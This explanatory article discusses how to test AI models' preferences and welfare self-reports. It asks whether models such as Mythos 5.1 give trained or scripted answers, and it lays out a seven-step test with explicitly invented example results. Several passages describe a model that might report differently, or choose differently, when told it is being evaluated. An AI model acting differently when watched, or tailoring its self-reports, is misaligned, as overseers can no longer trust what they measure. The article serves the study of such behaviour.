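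Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, said he knew of no training that should have made the self-reports less honest. Mowshowitz suspects that the model picked up what the company wanted from many smaller cues, and does not accuse Anthropic of training the answers deliberately. Mowshowitz also considers the possibility that Opus 4.7 reports honestly and has different preferences during evaluations. Interviews alone could not distinguish that from scripted answers, because the model would give the same answers in either case.

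The model's warnings about its own self-reports are also inconclusive, because training can produce a disclaimer just as it can produce the cheerful answer before it. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1 doubts its self-reports so often because its training data contained discussions of whether such reports are reliable. All three instances of the model that read a draft of the card objected to this explanation.

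Behaviour outside the interview would be more informative. Mythos 5.1 says it wants to be able to end conversations with abusive users. A tester could give it that ability during ordinary work, without mentioning welfare, and see whether it leaves when a user becomes abusive and stays when a user is merely demanding. Training could have shaped that behaviour too, but a script that covers only interviews would not explain it.

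### Preferences in an empty chat

Microsoft's *Models don't have preferences, they have context* (June 2026) criticises people who ask a model in a blank chat which web framework to use, count the answers and conclude that it prefers React, a popular set of tools for building websites. According to the article, the model names React because React dominates its training data, and it will recommend Svelte, a rival framework, when asked the same question in a project that already contains Svelte files. The article argues that the supposed preference never existed and advises testing models in realistic projects.

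The advice is sound, because a blank chat is one setting among many, and in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments the bare question often gave unusual results. But the conclusion does not follow from the example. Existing Svelte files are a good reason to recommend Svelte, since rewriting a project takes a lot of work. A model that recommends whatever framework a project already uses, and React when there is no project, is following a simple rule. That rule may reflect a desire to save the user work or a habit of continuing whatever is in the prompt.

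Microsoft's article also cites evidence that formatting alone can change accuracy on a benchmark by about five percentage points. It treats this as the same phenomenon, but the two differ because new delimiters give the model no reason to change its answer. A realistic project is also still only one setting, so a test run only in Svelte projects would show a very consistent preference for Svelte. To separate the desire from the habit, a tester could leave old Svelte files in the project and have the user explain that the team is deleting them and knows only React.

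### A test in seven steps

Suppose a tester suspects that a model prefers short replies in code reviews and long ones in tutorials. For each request, the tester prepares two accurate replies, one two lines long and the other a page long, and asks the model which to send.

The tester first sends each prompt 20 times, each in a new conversation and at the temperature real users get. Differences among the answers are random variation. If the model picks one of two options about half the time, it could be indifferent, or its choice could depend on something the prompt leaves out.

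**2. The tester rewords the question.** Two phrasings, each with the two possible replies in both orders, give four versions. Someone who has not seen the results should confirm that all four mean the same thing. The tester reports the largest difference between versions as well as the average.

**3. The tester changes two circumstances, one at a time.** Before collecting data, they write down one change that should matter, with the reason, and one that should not. In this example, asking for a tutorial on the same code instead of a review should matter, because a beginner needs the steps. Adding a sentence that says the conversation is part of a benchmark should not. Comparing the two results helps detect a model that reacts to any addition, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to on the well-being questionnaire.

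| Tutorial changes the choice | Benchmark sentence changes the choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A preference that depends on the task, as predicted |
| Yes | Yes | Sensitivity to the task and to being measured, or to any change in the prompt |
| No | No | A preference or habit that holds in both tasks, or a condition the tester has missed |
| No | Yes | A choice that depends on being measured, or on the added words |

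**4. Crossing the changes.** Writing each of the two tasks in four wordings, with and without the benchmark sentence, gives 16 prompts. Collecting 20 answers per prompt gives 320 answers. The invented results below show how often the model sends the short reply.

| | Without the benchmark sentence | With the benchmark sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 90% | 90% |
| Tutorial | 20% | 70% |

Changing the task makes a 70-point difference without the benchmark sentence, but only a 20-point difference with it. A tester who tried the benchmark sentence only on code reviews would have found no effect. The tester should also check that the pattern appears in each of the four wordings, since one odd phrasing can produce an apparent interaction.

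**5. Predict unseen cases.** The tester writes down the expected choice for 40 new requests, half reviews and half tutorials, then runs them without the benchmark sentence. If the rule holds at the rates in the table, about 34 predictions will be right. A result near 20 would suggest the rule fitted only the original prompts. Some of the new requests should come from a setting the tester has not used, such as a long project with many files.

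**6. Ask the model for its rule, and check it.** In a new conversation, the tester asks what the length of the model's replies depends on, then varies whatever the model names, as after the answer "depends". Even a correct answer might only be a good guess about what users want. If the model names the task but not the benchmark sentence, it has left out the part that a safety tester most needs. A tester could check Mythos 5.1's remark about its audience in the same way, by having an outside researcher ask the same questions and promise not to share the answers with Anthropic, although the model might not believe the promise.

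**7. Adding a trade-off.** The model has to give something up to send the reply it prefers. Requiring dull work is a better test than taking away coins that buy nothing, since Wang and colleagues found that many models avoid dull work. The tester could require the model to convert 5, 10, 20 or 40 temperatures before it may send the short reply, then lower the number again to see whether the rate of short replies recovers. If the rate never changes, the preference may be strong or the work may not bother the model. The tester should run this step in both tasks, because a model that wants brevity only in reviews has no reason to do extra work for it in a tutorial.

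Some published experiments already combine a sacrifice with a change of circumstances. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) observed how five models treat other models in seven environments. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more concern for another model when helping required less sacrifice, when the other model was larger and when it expressed more distress. Sacrifice and distress are easy to accept as reasons, but size is harder to judge, since Opus 4.8 might treat larger models as more likely to have experiences, or might just respond to a bigger number. Cassel and colleagues say they measure apparent concern, because helpful behaviour can have other causes.

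The tester should publish every result separately. For the invented model, the summary might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical prompts | Two answers agree 73% of the time |
| Rewording | Largest difference of 6 points |
| Task | 70 points without the benchmark sentence, 20 with it |
| Benchmark sentence | No effect in reviews, 50 points in tutorials |
| New cases | 33 of 40 predictions correct |
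| The model's own rule | Names the task, omits the benchmark sentence |
| Cost | Converts up to 20 temperatures in reviews, none in tutorials |
| Settings not tested | Other languages, conversations longer than one message |

A single consistency score for the 320 answers would be 56%. It would not show that the model has a clear preference in code reviews, or that its choices in tutorials change when it learns that someone is measuring them.
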